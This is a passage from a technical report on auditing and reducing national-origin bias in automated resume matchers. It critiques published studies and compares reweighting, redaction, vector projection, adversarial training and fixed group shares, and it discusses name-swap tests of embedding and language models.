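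The drop from ten to four might also mean that words like "india" had been helping Indian candidates with Indian ads, since they lost only two places on the Chinese ads and one on the Malaysian ads. In that case, something else about the Indian ads had cancelled out an own-country effect in the uncorrected table. This is a guess based on small numbers from three ads, but it shows why a tester should look at each country's ads separately. An employer in India that adopted this correction because of the 0.782 figure would still have a matcher that strongly favoured Malaysians.

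The ad's country seems to matter more after the correction than before. With the p-ratio, the chi-square total rose from about 1.2 to 12.2. If the selections were independent, a total that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The overlap between shortlists makes that percentage unreliable, but the correction clearly didn't make the three countries' ads give similar results.

The S-shaped function's gain in accuracy is also inconsistent across countries and shortlist lengths. The plain p-ratio left the number of qualified candidates at 56 of 90. The S-shaped function raised it to 62, but all six additional candidates came from the Malaysian ads, while the counts for the other two countries' ads stayed at 17 and 19. With shortlists of 15, both methods selected 84 qualified candidates out of 135, compared with 78 before correction, so the S-shaped function had no advantage over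 the plain p-ratio.

The GloVe results are better evidence that removing origin markers can help a matcher find qualified people. The S-shaped function raised GloVe's total from 45 to 58, with gains on all three countries' ads. Place names may have interfered more with an embedding that was barely better than chance to begin with. The overall figures support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the corrections improve both measures or leave them unchanged. But with GloVe and the plain p-ratio, the selection ratio fell slightly for the Indian ads, and match accuracy fell for the Chinese ads.

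### Results with tf-idf

Deshpande and colleagues report an overall selection ratio of 0.923 and a match accuracy of 86.66% for the S-shaped correction, but at different settings. The ratio is for λ = 50 and τ = 0.6, and the accuracy is for λ = 55 and τ = 0.32. If "audit" also had a p-ratio of 0.574 in their resumes, it would keep 21% of its weight at the first settings and all of it at the second. They don't report an accuracy for the first settings, and the plain p-ratio, which also reduces the weight of words like "audit", reached only 73% accuracy.

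The 0.923 doesn't match their other results either. They also report the share of selections that went to each country.

| | Chinese | Indian | Malaysian | Lowest share ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tf-idf | 11.1% | 42.2% | 46.7% | 0.24 |
| tf-idf with p-ratio | 25.6% | 33.3% | 41.1% | 0.62 |
| tf-idf with S-shaped function (λ = 50, τ = 0.6) | 26.7% | 31.1% | 42.2% | 0.63 |

The last column, which should equal the overall selection ratio, shows a real improvement, but the S-shaped function does no better than the plain p-ratio. The shares correspond to 24, 28 and 38 selections out of 90 for the S-shaped function, and 23, 30 and 37 for the plain one. The published ratios, however, make the S-shaped function look far better, at 0.923 against 0.367.

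The ratios for each country's ads are more favourable than they are for word embeddings. With the S-shaped function, they rose from 0.053 to 0.46 for both the Indian and the Malaysian ads, but fell from 0.727 to 0.5 for the Chinese ads. Chinese candidates had received most of their few selections from the Chinese ads, so they could be expected to lose some places there and gain places elsewhere when a correction removes Chinese markers.

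Deshpande and colleagues also list the most prominent words in the Chinese resumes before and after correction. "China" and "kong" dropped out of the top ten, "credit" and "fund" moved in, and "management", "financial" and "investment" stayed. This is good evidence that the method finds the obvious place names without removing general business vocabulary. It is weaker evidence about the words between these two groups, which are the ones affected by the choice of τ.

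Small changes in τ had a large effect on their results, and the selection ratio generally fell once τ passed about 0.6. They attribute the fall to the top of the S-curve moving beyond 1, so that even neutral words lose weight. But that would need a higher threshold, because with λ = 50 and τ = 0.8, a word with a p-ratio of 1 still keeps over 99.9% of its weight. More likely, so few words are left by then that the ranking depends on a handful of them.

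### Fitting and testing on the same resumes

Both teams calculated the p-ratios from the same resumes they used to test the correction. This makes the correction look better than it would on new applicants, because it also removes accidental differences in word use between these particular groups.

Accidental differences are common in groups this small. For example, if 5% of candidates from every country mention a specialised accounting program, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the groups of 28, 48 and 29 resumes never mentions it. The program's name would then have a p-ratio of 0, and the correction would delete a neutral skill. With 1,000 resumes per country, its p-ratio would average about 0.8.

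More common words have the same problem to a lesser degree. If a fifth of the candidates from every country used a word, its p-ratio would average about 0.55 in groups the size of those Li and colleagues had, even if each resume were counted only once. That is slightly below the 0.574 they report for "audit". Depending on how many resumes mention it, "audit" may have no connection with national origin.

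A tester can check for this by shuffling the country labels among the resumes and recalculating the p-ratios many times. If "audit" gets a value of 0.574 or lower in many shuffles, then getting 0.574 with the real labels is not evidence that the word marks a country. "Malaysia" would almost certainly pass this check. Leininger and colleagues use a simpler safeguard and ignore any word that occurs in fewer than ten resumes.

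The settings have the same weakness as the weights. Li and colleagues chose λ = 50 and τ = 0.4 because these values gave the best results on their 105 resumes and nine ads. If someone tries enough combinations, one of them will select a few more qualified candidates by luck, and luck could easily account for six more out of 90. Deshpande and colleagues describe λ = 50 and τ = 0.6 as untuned defaults, so their selection shares avoid this problem, but they used a different pair of values to report accuracy.

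The remedy is to keep some resumes and ads out of the fitting. The tester calculates the p-ratios on one part of the data, picks λ and τ on a second, and reports the selection ratio and match accuracy on a third, using the same settings for both measures. All versions of one person's resume have to go into the same part. Leininger and colleagues did this with their profiles, training on 80% and testing on the rest. With only 28 Indian resumes, a test set of one fifth would contain five or six people, so neither Singapore sample is large enough for a useful test of this kind.

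New resumes may also contain words that weren't in the fitting data, such as "Chengdu". These words have no p-ratio, so the developer has to choose a default. A default of 1 keeps all of them, including city names, while a default of 0 removes them all, including skills. A compromise would be to use the p-ratios of the nearest words in the embedding, but neither team tried this.

Finding and down-weighting these words requires resumes with reliable country labels. Deshpande and colleagues point out that their method needs the labels only for fitting, so an employer wouldn't have to ask each new applicant about their origin. Li and colleagues add that the method needs a medium to large amount of labelled data and isn't suited to small tasks such as reviewing a single resume. An employer would also need new labels for each new group, because weights from Chinese, Indian and Malaysian resumes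 can't be used to tell whether "manila" or "tagalog" gives Filipino candidates an advantage.

### Words that mark both a country and a skill

A larger sample would fix the accidental differences, but some words signal both where a person comes from and what they can do. If most of the Indian accountants in a pool belong to India's institute of chartered accountants and most of the Malaysian ones hold a British qualification, the names of both qualifications would get low p-ratios. The correction would then remove the best evidence that either group is qualified. The same problem arises with "Mandarin" when the job involves Chinese clients.

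A word's p-ratio can also reflect differences in occupation rather than origin. If more of the Chinese candidates in a sample have worked in investment, "accounting" will be less common in their resumes and its p-ratio will fall. For an accounting job, the correction would then help Chinese candidates by making accounting experience count for less. A tester can reduce this problem by calculating p-ratios among people with similar jobs, such as Chinese, Indian and Malaysian auditors, but this requires even more labelled resumes.

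Raising τ to catch more origin markers also loses more words like these. Lowering it lets through words that are each weakly associated with origin but together can be strong evidence of it. For example, if ten unrelated words are each 70% as common in Indian resumes as in Malaysian ones, they all keep their full weight at τ = 0.4. But if the two groups are the same size, a resume that contains all ten is about 35 times as likely to be Malaysian as Indian. Whether this changes who gets selected depends on how close those words are to the words in the ad.

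The weights at least make these choices visible. A recruiter can read the words with p-ratios between about 0.3 and 0.7 and restore "audit" without restoring "shanghai". This would take some time for a vocabulary of several thousand words, but it uses knowledge of the job that the word counts don't contain. The recruiter should do it before seeing the test results, because otherwise the choice of words becomes another setting tuned on the test data.

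## Removing origin signals by other means

Reweighting by p-ratio keeps every word in the resume and changes only how much each one counts. An employer can also delete words that signal national origin, alter the vectors, score only certain fields of the resume, or reserve places on the shortlist for each group. Researchers have tested several of these methods on gender bias but not on national-origin bias, and the two problems differ in ways that affect how well the methods work.

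### Redaction

Redaction deletes or masks names, places and other markers before the matcher reads the resume. It needs no origin labels, it works with any matcher, and anyone can check the result by reading it. But it removes only the markers the employer thought to list.

Removing origin signals usually starts with names, although other markers can reveal more. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), researchers asked four language models to guess the race or ethnicity of made-up candidates. From the name alone, the models identified Black candidates in 45.8% of their answers. With the full record, which could also mention an affiliation or a language, the figure was at least 98.5%. The researchers planted these clues, so real resumes probably reveal less, but removing the name would have left most of the clues in place.

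Place names seem to be the strongest signal of national origin. In Buyreu Real's test, deleting them removed most of the model's ability to tell people who felt local from those who felt foreign. Deleting the other proper nouns, such as employers and universities, had much less effect, and the model still correctly identified 63% of those who felt local and 57% of those who felt foreign.

School names can still reveal origin despite that last result. Buyreu Real sorted words one at a time, and "buenos" and "aires" were among the most revealing place words. Removing only the words classed as proper nouns would therefore have left "Buenos Aires" in the name of a university there. A redaction tool has to remove place names inside other names as well as in addresses.

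The test may also understate how much origin remains after redaction. The data don't include where each person lives, so a Spaniard who feels foreign in Germany counts as foreign, even though "Spain" and "Madrid" were more typical of people who felt local. Telling Chinese, Indian and Malaysian candidates apart in Singapore is probably easier.

Deleting more words from a resume hides more, but eventually makes the resume useless. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured this trade-off for gender with 709,000 resumes from eight US technology firms. They paired men and women with similar experience, degrees and skills, and trained classifiers to tell their resumes apart. The scores below give the chance that a classifier correctly picks out the woman's resume when given one random resume from a man and one from a woman. A score of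 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Deleted from the resume | Tf-idf classifier | BigBird |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | – |
| Names and IDs | 0.78 | – |
| Also gendered words such as "waitress" | 0.75 | – |
| Also hobbies | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Also the 5,000 most revealing words | – | 0.76 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing words | – | 0.72 |
| Also the 20,000 most revealing words | – | 0.64 |
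| Also the 40,000 most revealing words | – | 0.54 |

Deleting hobbies made almost no difference. BigBird, a model that takes context into account, detected signals in the redacted text that the tf-idf classifier missed. Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a model to predict which applicants got a callback. Its performance declined only after the gender score reached about 0.70, at roughly 10,000 deletions.

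The real trade-off could be better or worse than this. BigBird wasn't retrained after each deletion, and a retrained model might have found new clues in the remaining words. On the other hand, a model that predicts callbacks learns recruiters' preferences, so some of the lost performance may have come from reproducing their bias.

Hiding national origin might take fewer deletions, since place names carry so much of the information. But place names can also be relevant to the job, as when an employer needs someone who knows the Shanghai market. Buyreu Real suggests hiding them from the first automated pass and letting recruiters see them later.

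An employer can also redact the ad, editing one document per job instead of hundreds. This could reduce an own-country effect but would do little about an overall group advantage. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Job Ranking Systems Using Job Advertisement Neutrality* (2025) describes a related method for gender. A program finds gendered words in the ad, scores how neutral the ad is, and uses that score to re-rank the results. The researchers report that this made the ranking fairer and could also improve its performance.

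### Removing a direction from the vectors

Redaction either keeps "shanghai" or deletes it. Projection keeps the word but removes the part of its vector that points in a direction linked to origin. If g is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the new word vector is:

W′(t) = W(t) − (W(t) · g) g

Li and colleagues suggest adjusting word vectors in this way and expect it to be more elegant than reweighting, but they leave it for future work.

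The toy vectors used earlier show how projection would work. The Shanghai accountant's resume was (3, 1, 0) and the Mumbai accountant's was (3, 0, 1), where the first number stands for accounting. The direction from "mumbai" to "shanghai" is (0, 1, −1), divided by √2 to give it length 1. Projecting it out turns both resumes into (3, 0.5, 0.5), so they tie for every ad, and their accounting component is unchanged. Projecting the ad as well wouldn't change the ranking, because the resumes no longer have a component in that direction.

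Adding a third country causes a problem. If each vector gets a fourth number for Malaysia, a Malaysian accountant's resume might be (3, 0, 0, 1).

| Resume | Score with the Shenzhen ad | After removing the China–India direction |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.997 | 0.959 |
| Indian | 0.872 | 0.959 |
| Malaysian | 0.872 | 0.872 |

The Indian and Malaysian candidates tied before, but now the Indian candidate is well ahead for reasons unrelated to accounting. Removing a second direction, which separates Malaysia from the other two countries, would make all three candidates tie. In general, separating n groups can take up to n − 1 directions. The GloVe vectors that Li and colleagues used have only 100 numbers, so removing the directions that separate 101 countries could in theory leave nothing of the vector. Neighbouring countries probably share much of their direction, so removing fewer directions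 might be enough, but someone would have to decide which differences to leave in.

The right directions are also harder to find for nationality than for gender. Researchers can compare pairs such as "he" and "she", which differ in little besides gender, but "Shanghai" and "Mumbai" differ in many ways besides nationality. The alternative is to compare the average Chinese resume with the average Indian one, but if more of the Chinese candidates have worked in investment, the projection will also remove part of the vector for "investment".

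The method did little to hide even gender in a resume test. After names, gendered words and hobbies were removed, Parasurama and Sedoc's gender classifier scored 0.68 with ordinary Word2Vec vectors and 0.67 with the gender direction projected out. The most revealing words in the resumes included "forklift" for men and "ballet" for women, and the projection evidently left most such clues usable. Removing a direction based on city names could likewise leave clues in schools and phrasing.

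### Training a model to hide the trait

Adversarial training lets a program work out what to remove. One part of the model turns the resume into a new vector. A second part uses that vector to predict how suitable the candidate is, and a third uses it to guess the candidate's group. The third part learns to guess better, while the first learns to make those guesses fail. In effect, the first part tries to minimise:

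(error in predicting suitability) − λ × (error in guessing the group)

A larger λ hides the group more thoroughly, usually at some cost to the prediction of suitability.

Two recent studies applied this method to gender. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) compared nine ways of turning text into vectors, from GloVe to recent OpenAI models. *Addressing Bias in LLMs* (Peña, Fierrez and colleagues, 2025) used the language models BERT and RoBERTa. Both studies used FairCVdb, a set of 24,000 synthetic resumes, and trained models on suitability scores deliberately biased towards men. The table shows the resulting selection ratios between men and women.

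| | Nine models, top 100 (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys) | GloVe only, top 100 | BERT, top 500 (Peña and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.235–0.333 | 0.235 | 0.441 |
| Original text, adversarial training | 0.351–0.695 | 0.695 | 0.845 |
| Redacted text | 0.667–0.923 | 0.754 | 0.969 |
| Redacted text, adversarial training | 0.639–0.887 | 0.818 | – |

For all nine models, redaction alone gave a more even shortlist than adversarial training alone. Adding adversarial training to redacted text raised the ratio for five models, lowered it for three and left one unchanged. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys conclude that adversarial training complements redaction but can't replace it. Redaction also left some gender signals in the text, since a classifier could still identify gender from the redacted resumes 74.5% to 80.2% of the time, compared with at least 96.9% before redaction.

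The case for adversarial training is stronger if the aim is to find the best candidates. Using BERT, Peña and colleagues found that the shortlist after adversarial training included 83.0% of the people who belonged on it according to the unbiased scores, compared with 75.4% after redaction. They had redacted names, as well as words that a program flagged as influential, including "children", "family" and "husband". Some of those words may have carried useful information about the job.

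These results don't transfer easily to a matcher that adds up word vectors. In both tests, the model had learned a preference for men from the scores. A cosine matcher isn't trained on scores, so it has no such preference to block. A developer would first have to add a trainable part and find enough data to train it. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys had 19,200 training resumes, while Li and colleagues had 105.

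National origin also has many more groups. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys suggest using one classifier with several classes or several classifiers side by side, and warn that smaller groups make the results noisier. If the training data included only three Vietnamese resumes, the classifier would hardly learn to recognise Vietnamese candidates, so training would do little to remove their origin from the vectors. A low score for the built-in classifier would then look like success even if the vectors still revealed their origin. A tester should train a new classifier on the finished vectors and report its results for each country.

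That check matters even with two groups. When Peña and colleagues plotted the resume vectors after adversarial training, those of men and women were still visibly separate within each occupational sector.

### Scoring only skills, roles and education

A matcher can also score only a few resume fields, such as job titles, skills and education. Parasurama and Sedoc built resume vectors using only the words in a dictionary of skills, job titles and other job-related terms. They used these vectors to pair similar resumes but didn't test whether the vectors made screening fairer.

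Skill extraction keeps only the words in its dictionary, so it removes origin signals that nobody thought to put on a redaction list, such as a rare hobby or an unfamiliar village. It also removes new skills that the dictionary lacks.

The education and employment fields are the weak point. Deshpande and colleagues worked out where candidates came from by looking at their schooling and early jobs, so a matcher that keeps the names of schools and employers keeps the same evidence. These names reveal origin in several ways:

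- Many contain a place, such as "University of Mumbai", and a program that adds up word vectors will count "mumbai" as usual.
- Some contain no place but occur in the same contexts as a country's other words, as the name of a large Indian bank might.
- Professional bodies and qualifications are often national, even when the skill isn't.

An employer can replace the names of universities and past employers with categories, such as "bachelor's degree, accounting" and "bank, over 1,000 staff". This removes most of the origin markers, but also any information about the quality of the school. A languages field can also reveal origin. Tan and colleagues found that changing only that line affected which resumes language models preferred. The simplest solution is to leave the field out unless the job requires a language, and then to score only that language.

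Differences in wording can survive as well. Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, wrote profiles of recent migrants that used less common terms, such as "production worker" instead of "factory operative". Raters who saw no names, schools or employers gave these profiles an average of 3.04 out of 5, compared with 3.28 for long-term residents with non-European names. The researchers designed the two groups to be equally qualified and attributed the difference to the wording. An embedding should reduce this problem, because the two job titles have similar meanings. Converting every title to a standard code would remove it, if the program assigns the codes correctly for all groups.

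If a language model extracts the skills, the employer should remove the name first. When Leininger and colleagues had language models write resumes under Turkish names, some of the resumes listed Turkish as the mother tongue, apparently because the model inferred it from the name. The researchers had told the models to fill in missing details, so a tool with stricter instructions should do this less often.

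### Fixed shares for each group

The most direct way to equalize selection rates is to rank each group separately and take the best resumes from each, in proportion to the group's share of the applicants. Deshpande and colleagues tried this with tf-idf on their three groups of 45 resumes. This fixed the selection ratio at 1, but match accuracy fell from 90% to 76.7%. If the shortlists contained ten resumes per ad, as the other figures suggest, 69 of the 90 selections were qualified, down from 81.

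| Ads from | Match accuracy, tf-idf | Match accuracy, fixed shares |
|---|---|---|
| China | 90% | 80% |
| India | 80% | 60% |
| Malaysia | 100% | 90% |

Fixed shares leave all markers in place and don't change the ranking within each group, so a Chinese candidate who mentions Shanghai five times can still outrank an equally qualified Chinese candidate who mentions it once. This may disadvantage candidates who left their country early or who describe their experience in more international terms. The selection ratio doesn't measure this effect, because all of these candidates count as Chinese.

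Unlike reweighting, the method also requires every applicant's origin each time the employer uses it. Deshpande and colleagues point out that applicants may not want to provide this information. Guessing it from the resume would introduce new errors, and applicants with few markers of origin would be the most likely to be misclassified.

Small groups are another difficulty. If 6 of 200 applicants are Vietnamese, their share of a ten-person shortlist is 0.3 of a place. Rounding down would exclude them from every shortlist, and rounding up would more than triple their selection rate. An employer with many similar vacancies could give the group a place on about three shortlists in ten, but an employer with one vacancy can't. (Whether an employer may lawfully set such shares at all is a separate question.)

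### What recruiters do with a balanced list

A recruiter usually chooses from the matcher's shortlist, and those choices can reintroduce the gap. Fabris and colleagues tested this with 142 people recruited online, who chose one or three candidates for each of ten jobs in Western Europe. The lists contained 10 or 20 invented candidates with European or non-European names. Some of those with non-European names had studied and worked abroad.

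The researchers ordered the lists in three ways. One ranked candidates by the ratings of their qualifications, which gave the two groups almost equally prominent positions. Another put mostly European candidates near the top, and the third put mostly non-European candidates there.

| Order of the list | Approximate selection ratio, all tests | Approximate selection ratio when people relied heavily on the order |
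|---|---|---|
| Mostly Europeans first | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| By qualifications | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Mostly non-Europeans first | 0.99 | 0.98 |

Europeans had the higher selection rate in every row, even when the list was balanced. Putting non-Europeans first only brought the two groups level.

Names alone don't seem to explain the disparity. Participants shortlisted 18% of the non-European candidates whose schools and jobs were in Europe, and 17% of the Europeans. They shortlisted 12% of the candidates with foreign schools, foreign employers and less common wording. Hiding names from recruiters would probably have achieved little in this experiment. The profiles combined all three markers, so the result can't show which mattered most.

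Most participants weren't professional recruiters, so Fabris and colleagues also interviewed 12 people with recruiting experience. Some assumed that local candidates would know the language and the regulations or would fit in better, and one described relocation as risky and costly. Six considered the location and size of previous employers important. A recruiter who looks for this information will find it in the full resume even if it was removed from the matcher's input.

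When participants could see full profiles without clicking, they chose someone from the bottom half of the list 27% of the time, compared with 22% when they had to click for details. Telling them that an AI had selected the candidates had no clear effect. Fabris and colleagues recommend showing full profiles of skills and experience but delaying names and schools, so that recruiters look further down the list before they see the cues most likely to bias them.

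### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the employer can change and what it knows about its applicants.

| Situation | Where to start | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The employer can't change the vendor's matcher and has no origin labels | Redact places, including those inside school and employer names | Whether useful experience disappears with them |
| Ads favour candidates from their own country | Redact the ad, then the resumes | Whether the gap remains with an ad that has no markers |
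| The employer designs its own application form | Ask for standard job titles, skills and levels of education | Whether candidates from each country complete the form equally well |
| The developer can change the word vectors and has reliable labels for a few groups | Reweight by p-ratio, and try projection as an experiment | Results on new resumes and ads, for each country separately |
| The matcher learns from past hiring decisions and has thousands of labelled resumes | Redact, then add adversarial training | Whether a new classifier can still identify each group |
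| The employer knows every applicant's origin and has legal advice that allows fixed shares | Rank each group separately | Who gets selected within each group |

Redacting places is the sensible first experiment for a matcher that adds up word vectors, because it takes little work and removes the type of word that reveals the most about origin. If the gap between countries barely changes, the cause is probably school names, phrasing or qualifications. The tester can then remove school names and phrasing one at a time to see which matters.

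An employer should measure the selection ratio twice, once for the matcher's shortlist and once for the people the recruiter picks from it. If only the second ratio is low, further changes to the vectors won't help, and the employer needs to look at what recruiters see and how they choose.

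## Testing newer embedding models and language models

Down-weighting and projection both change the vectors of individual words, but many newer matchers have no fixed vector for each word. Some use a text embedding model, which represents a whole passage, including context, as one vector. Others give the resume to a large language model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models, and ask for a score. Researchers have tested both kinds of matcher mostly for race and gender disparities, so only part of the evidence concerns national origin.

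### What changes when a matcher reads context

A text embedding model splits a passage into words and parts of words, gives each one a starting vector, and repeatedly adjusts every vector based on the others. "Bank" therefore gets different vectors in "investment bank" and "river bank". The model combines the adjusted vectors into one vector for the passage, and the matcher compares the resume and the ad by cosine similarity as before.

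Because each word affects how the model represents the others, the score no longer breaks down into separate comparisons between resume words and ad words, so an employer can't cut "shanghai" to 14% of its weight. The employer can still delete the word, but has to run the model again to see the effect.

Shared origin markers, associations learned from the training text, and phrasing can all still cause disparities in newer models. Phrasing may matter more than it did with word embeddings, because newer models take word order into account.

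Training can add another source of disparity. Developers usually refine newer embedding models on pairs of texts, moving the vectors of matching texts closer together and the others further apart. If the pairs are old job ads and the resumes of the people hired, and Indian employers mostly hired Indian candidates, the model could learn to favour Indian candidates for Indian ads. A matcher that adds up ready-made Word2Vec vectors can't learn this, because it uses no hiring data.

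A language model can score resumes directly, without computing cosine similarity. It takes the job ad and the resume in one prompt and returns a number, a yes or no, or a choice between two candidates. Its answer can depend on anything it infers from the text, including the candidate's likely ethnicity.

### Name swaps with embedding models

Tests of these models usually change only the name on the resume. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) put different first names, all with the surname Williams, at the top of 554 resumes and compared them with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, including accounting. Three embedding models ranked the resumes, and the researchers checked whether the top 10% contained equal numbers from each group. The top 10% favoured White names in 85.1% of the tests and Black names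 in 8.6%.

The direction of this result depended on how common the names were. The researchers had chosen White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. With equally common names, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%.

This study covers only race and gender, but a test of national origin would face the same problem. The surname Wang is probably far more common in English text than most Tamil surnames, so swapping one for the other changes both the name's apparent origin and its rarity. A tester could use typical names to estimate what real applicants would experience, and equally common names to measure how much of the gap is due to rarity. Reporting only one of these results could be misleading.

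Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, measured how often small edits push a resume off a shortlist. They tested four commercial embedding models on 525 resumes written by a language model and 1,175 real ones, using 154 job ads. They took the top resumes for each ad, changed the name on each resume, and checked whether it stayed on the list. With a shortlist of five, a name from another race or gender group pushed the resume off the list 45.75% of the time.

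Much of this seems to be general instability. Replacing one White woman's name with another's had about as much effect as changing the race or gender. Even replacing the line breaks with spaces had a large effect, as the table shows.

| Change to the resume | Dropped off the shortlist, resumes written by a language model | Dropped off the shortlist, real resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Name from the other gender | 31.8% | 25.5% |
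| Name from the other race | 31.7% | 25.4% |
| Line breaks replaced with spaces | 28.0% | 15.4% |

These figures are averages over the four models and several shortlist lengths. The worst single result was for Mistral's model, where changing the spacing pushed 72.76% of the top five off the list.

The measure also counts only resumes that drop out of the top five, so random changes in the scores will produce dropouts in every group. To find out whether a group is at a disadvantage, a tester has to compare name changes in both directions. With Mistral's model, changing a man's name to a woman's removed the resume from the top five 63.28% of the time, while the reverse change did so 27.93% of the time. This is good evidence of a preference for men's names. The other three models leaned toward women's names, so a finding about one embedding model may not apply to another.

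Seshadri and colleagues also added clubs, awards and volunteering that fitted the candidate's group. Compared with changing only the name, this raised the dropout rate by 16.41 percentage points when a White candidate became Black, but by 2.90 points when a Black candidate became White. Signs of national origin elsewhere in a resume could plausibly have a similar effect. The researchers tested only Black and White men and women, and list nationality among the traits that still need testing.

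A test of national origin should include the same kind of baseline. Before comparing Shanghai with Mumbai, the tester can replace Shanghai with Shenzhen and count how many resumes drop off the shortlist. If each swap removes 30% of the resumes, and so does its reverse, the model is unstable, but the results are not evidence that it disadvantages candidates from India.

### The ManpowerGroup audit

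Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) did include markers of origin in their audit of an embedding matcher, and found no failures. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, they present the audit as an example of their method, not an assessment of any particular product. Most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

They used language models to write resumes for 100 candidates for each of five jobs, and then to make nine variants of each resume with the same qualifications but a different identity. An embedding model scored how well each version matched the job. The variants' average scores were 0.0013 to 0.0074 higher than the reference version's. Of 90 checks, 86 passed, none failed, and four, including one on the reference version itself, fell in a middle band that called for investigation.

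Each of the nine variants differs from the reference version in at least two characteristics, although the paper describes changing one at a time. The three variants with North African names show why the extra differences matter.

| Version | Name | Age | Home | Languages | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | French, man | Young | Close | French | No |
| Variant 4 | North African, woman | Young | Far | French, Arabic | Yes |
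| Variant 5 | North African, man | Older | Very far | French, English | No |
| Variant 8 | North African, woman | Older | Very far | French, Arabic | No |

All the candidates with North African names live far from the job. If their scores had fallen, either the name or the commute could have been the cause. A bonus for an extra language could also cancel out a penalty for the name. The audit is therefore relevant to national origin but can't measure its effect.

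A more serious problem is that the audit ranks each resume only against others of the same variant, so candidates with North African names compete only with each other. If the matcher took 0.05 off all their scores, the penalty would change only their average score. Their order and the shortlist would stay the same, so every check that uses ranks would pass. This includes the audit's version of the four-fifths rule, which measures how many people stay on the shortlist, not how often each group gets selected.

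The audit checks the average score but passes any shift of up to 0.02. The table shows how such a shift could affect a mixed pool. It uses the earlier example of 20 Chinese and 20 Indian candidates, whose scores run down from 0.895 in steps of 0.005, and adds a fixed amount to every Chinese candidate's score.

| Added to Chinese candidates' scores | Chinese and Indian candidates in the top ten | Selection ratio |
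|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 and 5 | 1.00 |
| 0.0074, the largest shift in the audit | 6 and 4 | 0.67 |
| 0.02, the largest shift that passes | 7 and 3 | 0.43 |

The effect would be smaller if the scores were further apart, but real scores can be close. In Wilson and Caliskan's test, resumes from the advertised occupation scored on average only 0.0437 higher than resumes from other occupations. Scores from different embedding models aren't strictly comparable, but a tolerance of 0.02 is nearly half of that difference.

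The shifts may also be small because a language model reduces each resume to an English summary before the embedding step. The summary covers the candidate's role, skills, specialty, expertise, education and domain. These fields have no obvious place for a name, a commute or a disability, so the embedding model may never have received most of the changes. In that case, the audit is encouraging evidence for scoring only selected fields, but provides little evidence about how the embedding model treats origin markers in a full resume.

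Ranks still moved by four or five places on average, perhaps because the language model summarised each version slightly differently. A check like Seshadri and colleagues' spacing test would help by measuring how far the ranks move when someone rewrites the resume without changing the identity.

The remedy needs no new resumes. The tester puts the French and North African versions of different people's resumes in one pool, ranks them, and compares the selection rates, rotating the identities between rounds as described earlier.

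### Language models that score resumes directly

Tan and colleagues' Singapore study is the closest recent counterpart to the two experiments with real resumes. It tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used 4,100 resumes in total. In the main test, a model chose between a resume with ethnic markers and the same resume without them. A win rate of 0.5 would mean the markers made no difference.

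The table gives win rates averaged over all jobs and models. The last column, counted from the study's lists, shows how many of each group's ten sets of markers include a rank or leading role, such as "captain", "president" or "sergeant".

| Markers | Average win rate | Sets with a rank or leading role |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.63 | 7 of 10 |
| Caucasian | 0.60 | 4 of 10 |
| Malay | 0.59 | 0 of 10 |
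| Indian | 0.58 | 1 of 10 |

Resumes with markers for any of the four groups did better than the resume without markers, probably because extra activities make a candidate look more accomplished. Chinese and Caucasian markers helped the most, and the ranking of the groups was broadly consistent across models. Tan and colleagues interpret the differences as bias.

The last column suggests another explanation. A Chinese candidate might be captain of the basketball team or president of the chess club, while a Malay candidate belongs to a sports team or an art club. An employer could reasonably prefer the captain. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that activities can signal skills, but argue that job relevance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern because the order was similar in male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations. That argument is less convincing for leadership, which could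 help with almost any job, than for a skill such as robotics, which is useful only in some.

In a smaller test that avoids this problem, Tan and colleagues removed the activities, volunteering and hobbies from the resumes and left only the line listing languages. They ran these resumes on four models and 98 jobs, none of which required a particular language. The Chinese version had the highest win rate with all four models. The gap in win rate between the highest and lowest groups was 0.133 for GPT-5-mini but only 0.008 for Mistral Small.

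This is the best evidence so far that an origin marker can change a language model's choice. The comparison between Chinese and Indian versions is especially well controlled, because nearly all of them list English and one other language. The Caucasian versions list three languages, so the model may favor them for the extra one.

It's still debatable whether a preference for Mandarin is unfair. Most Singaporeans are ethnically Chinese, and a model might treat Mandarin as useful for dealing with customers even though the job ad doesn't ask for it. An employer could test this by telling the model to ignore any language that isn't in the ad and rerunning the comparison. If the gap disappeared, the instruction would be an easy fix.

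Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the language line alone, with an F1 score of about 0.97 or higher, compared with 0.130 without any markers. But a model that can identify a candidate's ethnicity when asked doesn't necessarily use it when scoring, so the win rates matter more.

In a separate test, the models scored each resume from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group's versions got the top score for the job. They report the gap between the best and worst groups in percentage points, which can make a large disparity look small. For Qwen3-8B, versions got the top score 11.1% of the time on average and the gap was 3.6 points, which implies a selection ratio between 0.69 and 0.75. Mistral Small had a larger gap of 8.5 points, but its average was 67.2%, so its selection ratio was about 0.88. Qwen3-8B's lowest group was Caucasian men, so the order in the table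 doesn't hold for every model and test.

Asking the models to explain their decisions didn't reliably help. The average gap between groups rose slightly, from 0.065 to 0.072 in the direct comparisons and from 0.063 to 0.072 in the scoring test, but some models improved and others got worse.

### Why the Chinese results differ from 2020

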